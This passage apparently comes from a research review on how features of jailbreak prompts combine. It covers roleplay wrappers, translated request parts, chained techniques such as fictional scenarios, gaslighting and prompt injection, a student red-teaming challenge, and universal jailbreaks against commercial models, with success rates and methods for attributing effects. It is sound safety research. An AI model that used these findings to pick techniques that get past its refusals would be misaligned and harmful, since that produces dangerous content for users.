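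Each wrapper has only one wording of each segment. A paraphrase might have a different effect, and the average over four wrappers is weak evidence about a fifth. The models are also small, open models released in 2024 and 2025, and the main experiment ran Qwen3 without its reasoning mode. In a separate test with complete wrappers, reasoning before answering lowered Qwen3's harmful compliance from 97.4% to 91.6% on AdvBench and barely changed it on HarmBench. This suggests that reasoning alone gives little protection, but large commercial models could respond quite differently.

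### Translating parts of the request

An experiment that included closed models found almost no interaction, though with very different features. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, divided harmful requests into two parts. The request part states what the assistant should produce, and the operation part states the harmful content. In the harmless sentence "write a guide to growing tomatoes", the request part would be "write a guide" and the operation part would be "growing tomatoes". They kept the connecting words in English and either left each part in English or translated it into Chinese or Spanish, which gives nine versions of each request.

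Zhou and colleagues tested eight interactions in refusal on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek. Only the Spanish–Spanish interaction on DeepSeek was significant after correction for multiple tests, at +4.7 points (interval 2.1 to 7.9). The positive sign means that translating the second part lowered refusal by less than translating the first, so the effects of the two translations overlapped. The corresponding interaction in harmful compliance wasn't significant.

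Their rates of harmful compliance show the same pattern. The last column is calculated from the other four, and the bottom two models come from an exploratory extension.

| Model | All English | Request part in Spanish | Operation part in Spanish | Both in Spanish | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 3.7% | 9.6% | 10.1% | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 8.9% | −4.3 points |
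| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | −0.5 points |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 11.6% | 22.6% | 21.6% | −1.5 points |

Translating only the operation part has nearly the same effect as translating the request part as well. With 190 requests, the experiment could have missed an interaction of a few points, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the 35 points that Chowdhury and colleagues measured. The results for GPT-5.4-mini are less informative because it refused at least 97.4% of requests in every version.

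The labels in this experiment have better support. Two people checked 185 answers, and the main judge matched the resulting reference labels on 182 of them for refusal and 178 for harmful compliance. The selection of requests is narrower, though. Zhou and colleagues started with 300 and kept only those they could divide reliably and whose translations passed automatic checks. This left no copyright requests and only three chemical or biological ones.

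The contrast with the roleplay experiment fits the earlier idea that features exploiting the same weakness tend to be redundant. Both changes here are translations into widely used languages, whereas the roleplay experiment's scenario and output instructions have less in common. Neither study tested this explanation.

Even these simple factors are confounded with length. The translated operation part averages 14.3 characters in Chinese, compared with 5.3 for the request part. The operation part might therefore matter because it states the harm, or because translating it puts more foreign text in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing parts with equal amounts of translated text to find out which.

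### Framing and choice of actions in ordinary prompts

Interactions between framing and response instructions also occur when nobody is attacking the model. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 300 pairs of situations in which the next step was a specific action, such as sending data to a recipient. Each pair differed in one fact that determined whether the action was safe, such as whether a rule allowed the transfer. The researchers measured sensitivity to that fact by subtracting how often the model chose the action when it was unsafe from how often it did so when it was safe. Higher scores are better, and the test doesn't involve harmful compliance with a user's request.

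The experiment tested every combination of two factors, the framing and the available actions. The framing either presented the choice as a checkpoint or let the agent continue its work. The agent could either choose only between the proposed action and stopping, or take other actions as well.

| Model | Checkpoint, two choices | Checkpoint, open choice | Continuing, two choices | Continuing, open choice | Interaction |
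|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 42.2 | +12.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 38.2 | +28.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 28.1 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 18.0 | +18.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.1 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 | +13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.1 | 32.8 | 42.1 | 9.7 | −24.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 48.6 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 40.6 | +16.1 |

Values are in percentage points, and the 95% intervals of all six interactions exclude zero. On Mistral, limiting the model to two choices raised sensitivity by about 10 points at a checkpoint but lowered it by 18 when the agent was continuing its work. The effect also changed direction between the two framings on Gemma, GLM and MiniMax. On DeepSeek, the limit raised sensitivity under both framings, but far more without the checkpoint, so its interaction has the opposite sign.

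Each factor again changes several things at once. The checkpoint text also tells the model that no tool will run and that there will be no further turn, so Chen and colleagues treat the framing effect as the effect of the whole protocol. The wording that limits the model to two choices also differs between the two framings, which could contribute to the interaction. Making other actions available affected the results even though the models chose one in only 111 of the 21,600 answers in which they could have.

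## Experiments that chain two known techniques

Chowdhury and colleagues took complete jailbreaks apart. Bugnot and colleagues instead combined each of twelve known techniques, most of them weak on their own, with every other, and found that few pairs were stronger than the techniques alone.

In their procedure, a language model rewrites the harmful request using one technique, and a second step rewrites the result using another. For example, the first step might turn a harmless question, such as why volcanoes erupt, into a short story, and the second might translate the story into Welsh. Reversing the order can produce a different prompt, so each order counts separately, giving 132 ordered pairs. The researchers ran every pair on the 520 AdvBench requests against DeepSeek Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, which comes to about 206,000 answers.

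The experiments used these older models because differences between pairs of techniques would be hard to see in a model that refuses nearly everything. As a result, the findings are weak evidence about the systems people use now.

An answer counted as a success only if one judge model labelled it unsafe and another labelled it as fulfilling the original request. The second condition matters because two rounds of rewriting can change the request. Bugnot and colleagues report an accuracy figure for the safety judge but not for the intent judge.

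### Two tests for a pair

A pair of techniques had to pass two tests on a given model. The first, which Bugnot and colleagues call completeness, is whether both changes survive in the final prompt. If translating a story strips out the story, the result is an ordinary translated request and can't be used to judge the combination. A classifier for each technique checked whether it was present in the final prompt. On 266 hand-labelled prompts, the classifiers were right 91.67% of the time on average. A pair needs two correct verdicts, so if the errors are independent, only about 84% of the combined verdicts would be right. All 266 prompts also came from the same harmful request, so the classifiers' accuracy on the other requests is unknown.

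A pair passes the other test, validity, if it has a positive gain over its best component. The pair's rate is calculated only from requests where both changes survived. The researchers dropped every pair that survived less often than the median pair for that model, because a rate based on a handful of prompts would be unstable. For DeepSeek, the cut-off was 134 of the 520 requests.

### The techniques on their own

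These are the success rates of the twelve techniques used singly:

| Technique | What the rewriting does | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenario | places the request in a story | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| Gaslighting | adds false claims about what is acceptable | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Cognitive hacking | argues for the request with a fallacy | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
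| Privilege escalation | claims special access | 12.9% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Roleplay | gives the model a role | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| N-shot | adds examples of compliance | 7.7% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
| Forced completion | leaves a text for the model to finish | 6.7% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
| Translation | changes the language | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Encryption | encodes the request | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Paraphrasing | rewords the request | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
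| Prompt injection | tells the model to ignore earlier instructions | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Obfuscation | scatters symbols through the words | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | | **11.9%** | **14.8%** | **7.0%** |

The fictional scenario scores about three to four times as high as the next highest on every model and raises all three averages, which would otherwise be 7.3%, 9.8% and 3.4%. Roleplay is weak, much as the persona segment was when Chowdhury and colleagues tested it alone.

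### Order, and changes that erase each other

In most chains that began with obfuscation, none of the 520 final prompts showed traces of both techniques. The next rewriting step received garbled text and presumably either cleaned it up or couldn't process it. Encryption followed by paraphrasing failed in a similar way. Changes of meaning survived much more often. In chains with gaslighting, an average of about 420 of the 520 prompts per chain kept both changes.

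So part of the order effect arises before the target model sees the prompt. The technique applied last can overwrite the one before it, and techniques that alter characters are the easiest to overwrite. The chaining study doesn't address the separate question of whether a model responds differently when a persona comes before a scenario or after it.

Techniques that disguise text can also interfere with each other because models often can't read a prompt that has been through several transformations. For this reason, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, allowed at most one encoding or similar transformation per prompt.

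A chained attack can keep both changes intact and still rarely succeed. When Bugnot and colleagues paired prompt injection with obfuscation, translation, encryption or paraphrasing, both changes survived in an average of 338 of 520 prompts, but the success rate was 0.76%.

### Few pairs beat both of their parts

Depending on the model, roughly 7 to 18 of the 132 ordered pairs (5% to 14%) passed both tests. Bugnot and colleagues conclude that no pair improved success on all three models. Chains that used gaslighting, cognitive hacking or translation and ended with n-shot examples succeeded on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4.

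The percentages somewhat understate how often usable chains produced gains, because they are calculated over all 132 pairs. About half of those pairs couldn't pass because the researchers had dropped them for poor survival. Among the remaining pairs, roughly 10% to 28% beat both components.

That is still low. If combining techniques did nothing, so that each remaining pair was exactly as effective as its stronger component, random variation alone would put somewhat under half of the pairs above the line. Far fewer were above it, so most of these chains seem to have been less effective than the stronger technique alone, unless the requests on which both changes survived were unusually hard.

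### When the gain belongs to one component

On GPT-4, paraphrasing alone succeeded 0.2% of the time and a fictional scenario alone succeeded 46.6% of the time. If paraphrasing followed by a fictional scenario succeeded 40% of the time, the chain would beat paraphrasing by almost 40 points and look like strong synergy, but it would still do worse than the fictional scenario alone. Bugnot and colleagues report that chains ending in fiction generally did far better than the weak technique they started with but worse than fiction by itself. Putting fiction first usually lowered the success rate further.

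Their results are not entirely consistent. They conclude that no pair of techniques improves results on every model, but in a table of chains that begin with gaslighting, they mark the one that ends in fiction as a gain on all three. If that means a gain over both techniques used alone, it contradicts their conclusion. If it means a gain over gaslighting only, there is no contradiction, but they are crediting the chain with fiction's strength. They also give fiction followed by gaslighting as an example of synergy, although they had reported that chains starting with fiction generally did worse than fiction alone.

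The same problem appears in a cipher attack that looks like a single technique. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested bijection learning, which teaches a model a substitution code through examples and then sends the harmful request in that code. The paper varied how many letters the code changes and how many examples the model sees. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, the most successful setting left all 26 letters unchanged and reached 81%. With the same number of examples, the attack succeeded on 23% of requests when the code changed eight letters and on 17% when it changed all of them. The code apparently made the attack less effective on this model. Without the success rate of the plain request, it is impossible to tell whether the teaching examples helped.

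### How far to trust the count

As mentioned earlier, pairs and single techniques were scored on different requests, which could easily change which pairs pass. For example, a technique might work on 20% of all 520 requests but on 30% of the 134 where both changes survived, because those are easier. A chain that scores 25% on the 134 would pass, even though it did worse than the single technique on the same requests. The bias could also hide real gains. Bugnot and colleagues could settle this with data they already have, by recomputing the single-technique rates on each pair's surviving requests.

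The paper doesn't name the model that did the rewriting. Survival is a property of the prompt, so it shouldn't depend on which model later answers it, yet the survival counts differ between the three targets. Perhaps the researchers generated fresh prompts for each target, or perhaps each target rewrote its own. In the second case, a model could appear to resist a chain only because it was bad at writing it.

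The results also lack significance tests and confidence intervals. If the stronger technique succeeds on about 15% of 520 requests, and the pair's rate is based on 134, the difference has a 95% margin of error of roughly 7 points (treating the two sets of answers as independent), so any smaller gain could be noise. The threshold is weakest where both techniques almost never work. On GPT-4, prompt injection never worked and paraphrasing worked on 0.2% of requests, so a chain of the two would pass even if it succeeded on only 0.76%.

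The paper also gives no success rate for the unmodified requests. The researchers assume that the models reliably block these requests, and the models probably do block most of them, but nobody can calculate the interaction between two techniques without the actual rate.

### Requests that only one prompt unlocks

Comparing average success rates doesn't show which requests each prompt works on. Suppose fiction works on 50 of 100 requests, and translation works on 10 of those 50. A chain of the two works on 40, including 20 on which both techniques had failed separately. The chain fails the validity test because it works on fewer requests than fiction alone, but a developer would want to know about those 20 requests.

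There is some evidence that different prompts work on different requests. In an attack called PAIR, one language model keeps revising a prompt in response to the target's answers. Maple and colleagues ran PAIR with three sets of instructions for the attacking model. The best set succeeded on 69% of 100 requests on Mistral-7B, while at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. The figures were 75% and 93% on the very small Qwen3-0.6B. Part of this increase must come from having three attempts instead of one, and running the best set three times would have shown how much.

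The same results imply a stricter standard than the validity test for whether a chain is useful to an attacker. Someone who knows two techniques can send two separate prompts, so a chain is worth building only if it does better than trying both in turn.

### Why the roleplay experiment found so much more

Chowdhury and colleagues measured large interactions, while Bugnot and colleagues found that combining techniques rarely helps. The difference in criterion can't explain the disagreement on its own, because every pair of roleplay segments also beat either segment alone. The strength of the fictional scenario doesn't explain it either, because 110 of the 132 chained pairs don't include that scenario. In those pairs, the strongest single technique reaches only 24.4%, which leaves plenty of room for a gain.

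A more likely explanation is how the prompts were written. The roleplay researchers wrote the parts of each wrapper to fit together and left the request unchanged. In the chaining study, a model rewrote the request twice without regard for whether the two changes suited each other, and each rewrite could make the request less clear or damage the other change. The survival test removes the worst cases, but a prompt with recognisable traces of both techniques can still be confusing.

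The two studies also sample different combinations. The roleplay wrappers drew on earlier jailbreaks, so interactions were likely from the start, whereas Bugnot and colleagues tried every pair. A few well-made prompts can have large joint effects even if most arbitrary pairings have small or negative ones. Only the chaining study provides evidence of how common gains are.

Timm and colleagues saw how much the choice of techniques matters when they tested models that were current in July 2026. They assembled prompts from a set of 67 techniques, combining them at random for 1,000 prompts and as one experienced tester specified for another 500. They counted a prompt as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

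| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random prompts | Among 500 expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Random combinations of techniques seldom produced a reliable attack, while an expert tester's combinations often did, at least on two of the models. This resembles the contrast between arbitrary chains and written wrappers. But the tester may have succeeded by picking stronger techniques rather than by matching them well. Averaged over the random prompts, the techniques the tester favoured raised the success rate, while those the tester left out had almost no effect or lowered it. These averages don't show whether two techniques work better together.

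The earlier paper *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes a method that sends many random variations of a request, for example with shuffled or oddly capitalised letters, until one works. Adding an optimised opening text raised success rates across text, image and audio inputs. The final rate for image inputs more than doubled on Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash. One way of producing the opening failed on Claude models with text, so the researchers chose another for those models. Bugnot and colleagues ruled out this kind of adjustment, so they describe their results as a lower bound on what chaining can do.

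Differences between the target models may also explain some of the gap. The roleplay experiment used small open models, and the chaining study used none of those models. Wei and colleagues had already found that elaborate combinations that worked on GPT-4 failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The choice of requests is a less likely cause, because both studies drew on AdvBench. To separate the remaining explanations, a study would have to combine the same techniques both by hand and by automatic rewriting, then test both versions on the same models.

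## Collected attacks and features that are not independent

In the experiments so far, researchers decided which features to combine. When people write their own attacks, they choose the features, so a feature's success rate also depends on who used it, for which task, and with which other features.

### A red-teaming challenge in Rome

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, collected attacks from 48 master's students at Sapienza University. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small open model trained on Italian and English text. The researchers divided the students into groups and gave them nine tasks. In some, students tried to elicit gender bias, ethnic bias, private data, information that could cause physical or other harm, and false statements. In the others, the model had standing instructions, and students tried to make it break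 an arbitrary rule, reveal a secret word or disclose the instructions. "Success" is a broader category here than in the earlier experiments because it includes harmless outputs, such as the secret word.

The students produced 1,364 conversations with about three attacking messages each, and 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers labelled the techniques in each conversation by hand and grouped the techniques into seven families. A conversation could have several labels. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

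| Family | Conversations | Successes | Success rate | Success rate of all other conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (gradual escalation, planted examples, false facts) | 198 | 34 | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% | 13.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% | 13.7% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% | 15.0% |
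| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% | 13.8% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% | 14.0% |
| *Ready-made trigger texts from automated search* | 51 | 12 | 23.5% | 13.2% |
| *No technique* | 110 | 7 | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Persona and framing both belong to the impersonation family, so these figures can't show whether the two reinforce each other. Conversations with the impersonation label succeeded 3.1 percentage points more often than the rest. The 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 3.6 points even if the conversations were independent, and they weren't, because each student wrote about 28 of them.

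Many conversations combined families. Leaving out direct requests and ready-made triggers, the average is about 1.9 families per conversation, both overall and among the successful ones. These averages assume that the researchers gave the ready-made triggers no family label. So students who drew on more families didn't succeed noticeably more often.

The results for individual techniques don't favour combinations either. On their own, short trigger phrases succeeded in 12 of 41 conversations (29%) and gradual escalation in 12 of 36 (33%). The most successful pair, which succeeded in 6 of 20 (30%), combined prefix injection, which usually tells the model how to begin its answer, with a legitimate goal set beside the harmful one. But prefix injection succeeded 31.1% of the time across all its combinations, so the pair shows no gain over its best component. With only 20 conversations, the pair's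 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%, so a real gain or loss could easily go unnoticed. DAN, which is already a combination, succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations (32%).

### How people's choices shape the rates

The tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Students succeeded in 48% of their attempts to make the model break the arbitrary rule, and Giarrusso and colleagues acknowledge that this skewed the overall results. A technique that students used mostly on this task would look effective overall. When the researchers left the task out, DAN was the most effective combination. Comparing techniques within each task is fairer, but it leaves very few conversations per technique.

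The labels also apply to whole conversations. A student who keeps failing may try one technique after another, so a failed conversation can collect many labels and make combinations look less effective. Gradual escalation can look more effective, because every extra turn is another chance to succeed. Successful conversations were only slightly longer than average (3.02 messages compared with 2.85), so neither effect seems to have dominated.

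The low rate for direct requests is similarly ambiguous. Techniques probably do help, as Giarrusso and colleagues infer from it, but nobody assigned students to ask directly, and those who did may have been making a first attempt or working on a harder task.

Differences in testers' skill can even produce an apparent interaction. Suppose experienced testers succeed 40% of the time and beginners 10%, whatever persona or format they use, because the experienced testers word their requests better. If experienced testers write half of the prompts that have both a persona and a format instruction, and beginners write everything else, the combination succeeds 25% of the time and all other prompts 10%. The two features then appear to have an interaction of 15 percentage points, although neither has any effect.

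Timm and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating each technique's effect only from their random prompts. They subtracted the success rate without the technique from the success rate with it. Their expert tester used some techniques so consistently that it would have been hard to estimate the effect of each one from the expert's prompts alone.

Labelling errors add to the difficulty. Giarrusso and colleagues note that some of their techniques overlap, even across families, and they don't report how often two annotators agreed. When they asked GPT-5 to name the techniques in 91 successful conversations, it found on average only 22% of the families that people had labelled, or 26% when it had the list of categories. If a model labelled a much larger collection this way, it would often miss features that were present.

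### A worked example of confounding

Confounding means mistaking the effect of one feature for that of another that tends to occur with it. Suppose a researcher collects 200 prompts, half of which use a persona, and only a format instruction affects the model. Prompts with a format instruction succeed 30% of the time, and those without one succeed 5% of the time. But writers who use a persona also tend to specify the format, so 80 of the 100 persona prompts have a format instruction, compared with 20 of the 100 others.

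| Features | Prompts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona and format instruction | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Persona only | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Format instruction only | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Neither | 80 | 4 | 5% |

Overall, 25 of the 100 persona prompts succeed, compared with 10 of the 100 others. The persona doesn't explain this 15-point gap, because prompts with the same format succeed equally often with or without it.

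This comparison works only if the researcher has recorded the format. It also relies on the two small groups, and the estimate of the interaction depends on them even more. One more success among the 20 persona-only prompts would change that estimate by 5 points. The estimate's 95% margin of error is about 25 points, compared with 20 if each row had 50 prompts.

A stronger habit makes the margin much wider. If 95 of the persona prompts and 5 of the others had a format instruction, it would be about 46 points. Assuming equal variance in every group, the estimate of the interaction from those 200 prompts would be only as precise as one from 38 prompts spread evenly over the four rows. If every persona prompt had a format instruction, nobody could estimate the interaction.

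### Text as a treatment

Researchers who study how texts affect readers have long had the same problem. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* is an early attempt to estimate the effect of a property of language from existing texts. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) gives the example of how a negative product review affects sales. The researcher can observe only what the text conveys, not what the writer intended. The tone may also be correlated with other things that affect sales, such as the type of product.

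*Text-Transport* (2023) defines the natural effect of a property as one that includes whatever usually comes with it. Optimistic texts tend to express positive emotion, for instance, so the natural effect of optimism is partly the effect of positive emotion. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, estimate the effect of the property alone. Let Y(1, c) be the outcome when the text has the property and the rest of the text is c, and Y(0, c) the outcome when it lacks the property. The isolated effect is the average of

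Y(1, c) − Y(0, c)

with c drawn from the same distribution in both cases. In the example above, the persona's natural effect is 15 points and its isolated effect is zero.

One way to estimate the isolated effect is to weight each prompt by how unusual its features are. A persona prompt gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of a persona given the rest of the prompt. That probability is 80% for prompts with a format instruction and 20% for those without, so the weights are 1.25 and 5. The 80 persona prompts with a format instruction then count as 100, as do the 20 without one. When the prompts without a persona are weighted the same way, the success rate is 17.5% both with and without a persona, so the false effect disappears.

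The method requires overlap, meaning that the property must be present in some texts and absent in others, whatever the rest of the text looks like. According to Lin and colleagues, a more detailed description of the rest of the text predicts the outcome better but makes overlap worse, because some details occur almost only with the property. The weights then become extreme, and a few texts determine the result. A crude description avoids extreme weights but may leave out the feature that causes the confounding. Lin and colleagues therefore also calculate how strong an omitted feature would have to be to reverse the sign of the estimate. Their method recovered the known true effects on Amazon reviews with simulated helpfulness votes.

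Unlike people who study reviews, jailbreak researchers can test any text they like instead of relying on what others have written. But they still have to choose the distribution of c. When features interact, a feature's isolated effect can depend heavily on this choice, and the figure is correct only for the distribution chosen. In the earlier example, a persona adds 2 points without a framing and 40 points with it. If 20% of prompts have the framing, the persona's isolated effect is 9.6 points. If 80% do, it is 32.4 points.

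### Features that contain or exclude each other

Some features are subtypes of others. In the Rome taxonomy, presenting a request as a game is a kind of harmless-looking context, and imitating an unrestricted AI is a kind of role play. Imitating an unrestricted AI accounted for 240 of the 331 role-play cases in combined attacks, so the role-play result mostly reflects that subtype. A prompt can't include the game without the harmless-looking context, so two of the four cells needed to measure an interaction are the same or don't exist.

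Other features rule each other out. An answer can't be both a single word and a table with ten rows. Researchers can treat such alternatives as levels of one factor. The interaction between two levels of that factor is then undefined, but each level can still interact with other factors.

### Position and survival

A feature's effect may depend on where it appears in the prompt. If an experiment always puts the persona first and the format instruction last, its result for the persona may not hold when the persona comes at the end. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) cites work in which the order of examples changed models' test scores and the positions of products changed which one an AI shopping agent chose.

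Testing every order of features requires many more tests than testing every combination. Three features give 8 combinations but 16 ordered arrangements, and five give 32 combinations but 326 ordered arrangements. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes a method by Nakamura and Imai that estimates the effects of sequences of features and of their positions, which could reduce the number of tests.

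Collections also leave out most of the failures, because people share prompts that work. Suppose people try 400 prompts, 100 for each combination of persona and format instruction. No prompts work with neither feature, 40 work with only a persona, 40 with only a format instruction and 60 with both. In a collection of the working prompts, all 40 without a format instruction have a persona, compared with 60 of the 100 that have a format instruction. The features look like substitutes, although people combined them independently. Researchers also can't calculate success rates from the collection without knowing how many prompts failed.

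Prompts can also stop working after people share them. Timm and colleagues adapted published attacks instead of copying them because they expected providers to have patched their models against the exact wording of well-known prompts. A well-known prompt may therefore fail today because a provider recognises it, so its failure is only weak evidence of whether its features still work together.

Researchers also select prompts. Timm and colleagues tested their variants on small samples, then ran the full set of requests only on those that passed. The chaining study dropped pairs of changes that erased each other. These steps save money or remove uninformative cases, but the remaining prompts no longer represent the original combinations.

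### Fixed segments and regression

An experimenter can make the features independent by writing the segments in advance and testing every combination, as the roleplay experiment did. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, did this on a larger scale with a harmless task. They asked two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, for the sum of 3 and 2. Each prompt began with one of seven instructions or none, followed by any subset of ten worked examples and then the question. Five of the examples were right and five were wrong. The segments always came in the same order, so there were 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts.

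They then fitted a regression, which gives each segment a coefficient for how much it changes the score on average. Without interactions, the regression explained 72% of the variation in the score for Mistral and about 76% for GPT-OSS. Adding interactions between two, three or four examples raised the number of coefficients to 393, and a penalty set many of the small ones to zero. This version explained about 85% of the variation for Mistral and about 80% for GPT-OSS.

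An additive regression can fit well on average and still be wrong about the bare question, which is the baseline for the other prompts. Each prompt's score here is the probability of the right answer with that prompt divided by its probability with the bare question, so the bare question scores exactly 1. The additive regression predicts 1.6 for Mistral and 3.3 for GPT-OSS. A jailbreak researcher who used such a regression to estimate the success rate of plain requests could miscalculate every gain over that rate.

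In a further regression that kept only significant terms, most of the selected interactions between two wrong examples were positive (11 of 14 for Mistral and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS), so a second wrong example usually did less damage than its separate effect would suggest. In the additive regression, telling GPT-OSS to act as a mathematics expert had one of the largest effects, and it was negative. But Lauziere and colleagues didn't include interactions between instructions and examples, so their results can't show whether this effect depended on the examples.

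Fixed segments usually come in only one wording, as in the roleplay experiment. Mohammadi shows how this can mislead in an experiment where a model chooses between two flights. Adding the word "only" before the lower price raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Mohammadi then applied every combination of ten small changes to the wording and layout, producing 1,024 versions of the same question. Adding "only" raised the probability in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248, so a test of one wording could have produced any of these results.

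Regression on collected prompts is even harder because, although it can adjust for every feature the researcher recorded, it can't supply combinations that are missing from the data. If nearly all persona prompts also fix the format, the estimates for the persona and its interaction with the format depend on a few prompts or on the assumed form of the regression. Adding a penalty doesn't solve this, because when two features almost always occur together, the regression may keep either one and drop the other.

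### Rewrites that change one feature

A researcher can ask a language model to rewrite each prompt so that only one feature changes, instead of assembling prompts from segments, but the rewrite usually changes other things too. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) uses this method, for example, to make texts more or less angry. It notes that a rewrite may fail to change one aspect while preserving the others, and recommends checks such as human review.

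Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a partial correction while studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They had GPT-4o rewrite texts to change one feature, but it also corrected spelling mistakes in almost every text, despite instructions to change nothing else. In one example, a misspelled film review that started with a vowel scored −7.6. A rewrite that started with a consonant scored −5.6, and the score stayed the same when GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, so the improvement came from the corrected spelling. Reber and colleagues therefore compare the first rewrite with the second, since GPT-4o has corrected the spelling in both.

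One test of the method added spelling mistakes only to reviews that started with a vowel. The first letter itself should have almost no effect on the score. As the number of mistakes grew, starting with a vowel appeared increasingly harmful to the score in both the raw comparison and the comparison of originals with single rewrites, but the effect estimated from double rewrites stayed near zero. On ordinary data, using double rewrites also reduced the apparent preference of several reward models for long answers.

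The correction assumes that rewriting causes the same unwanted changes in length and tone whether it adds or removes a feature. For a persona, that seems doubtful, because adding one makes a prompt longer and removing one makes it shorter. The correction also assumes that the unwanted changes do not interact with the feature under study. If rewriting makes a request clearer, and a persona helps only when the request is clear, the double rewrite measures the persona's effect on unusually clear requests. This second assumption needs particular care in a study that looks for interactions between features.

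### Leaving out impossible combinations

Researchers can also rule out unworkable combinations in advance, as Timm and colleagues did by limiting each prompt to one transformation. They built each prompt around exactly one of 23 main strategies, such as a document with gaps for the model to fill, and added optional features at random. These restrictions still allowed more than 100 million possible prompts. The random choice keeps most of the optional features independent of each other, which makes their average effects easy to interpret.

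The restriction on transformations still creates some dependence, because a prompt with one encoding can't have another. Suppose every encoding raises the success rate by 10 points, and half of the prompts without Base64 use some other encoding. Comparing prompts with and without Base64 would show a gain of only 5 points. The right comparison is with prompts that have no transformation.

A researcher also has to decide which combinations are impossible, and may exclude one that a patient attacker could get to work. The results then apply only to the remaining combinations. To find out which features reinforce each other, the researcher still has to compare the success rates of specific combinations, and a random sample of 1,000 may contain few examples of each.

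### Shapley attribution

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Applied to a prompt, it adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with its average contribution. With two features, the persona's credit is

½(p₁₀ − p₀₀) + ½(p₁₁ − p₀₁)

The credits always add up to the difference between the full prompt and the plain one. Their drawback for jailbreak research is that they hide the interaction. The table compares the earlier example of an interaction with an invented additive attack:

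| | Attack with an interaction | Additive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 2% | 2% |
| Persona only | 4% | 23% |
| Framing only | 10% | 29% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |
| **Persona's credit** | **21 points** | **21 points** |
| **Framing's credit** | **27 points** | **27 points** |

Each feature alone is nearly harmless in the first attack but dangerous in the second. The rule splits the first attack's 38-point interaction equally between the features, so the credits are identical. Mohammadi recommends reporting each Shapley value alongside the effect of adding the feature on its own and the effect of removing it from the full prompt. For the persona in the first attack, these effects are 2 and 40 points, and the difference between them is the 38-point interaction.

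Mohammadi's results show that the credit alone can mislead. One sentence stating that the respondent was a consumer lowered the probability that Gemma 4 12B would choose the cheaper flight from 0.915 to about one half, but the sentence received only about 1% of the credit. Much of its effect came from changing how the model responded to the rest of the prompt. The credit also depends on how the researcher divides the prompt, because words grouped together share their credit.

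Most of the prompt versions used to calculate a Shapley value are ones nobody would write. For example, the calculation includes prompts that tell the model to stay in character but give it no character. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where the standard calculation can combine "never married" with "husband". *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) warns that a model's behaviour on such inputs can make its Shapley values badly misleading. It cites work in which other researchers hid a model's bias from its Shapley values by changing the model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs.

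Lauziere and colleagues adjusted the formula to leave out combinations their design doesn't allow, such as two instructions at once. The adjusted values correlated at 0.97 and 0.997 with the coefficients of the additive regression. Lauziere and colleagues regard this as a validation, but the close agreement is unsurprising because both methods average the same 8,192 results in slightly different ways.

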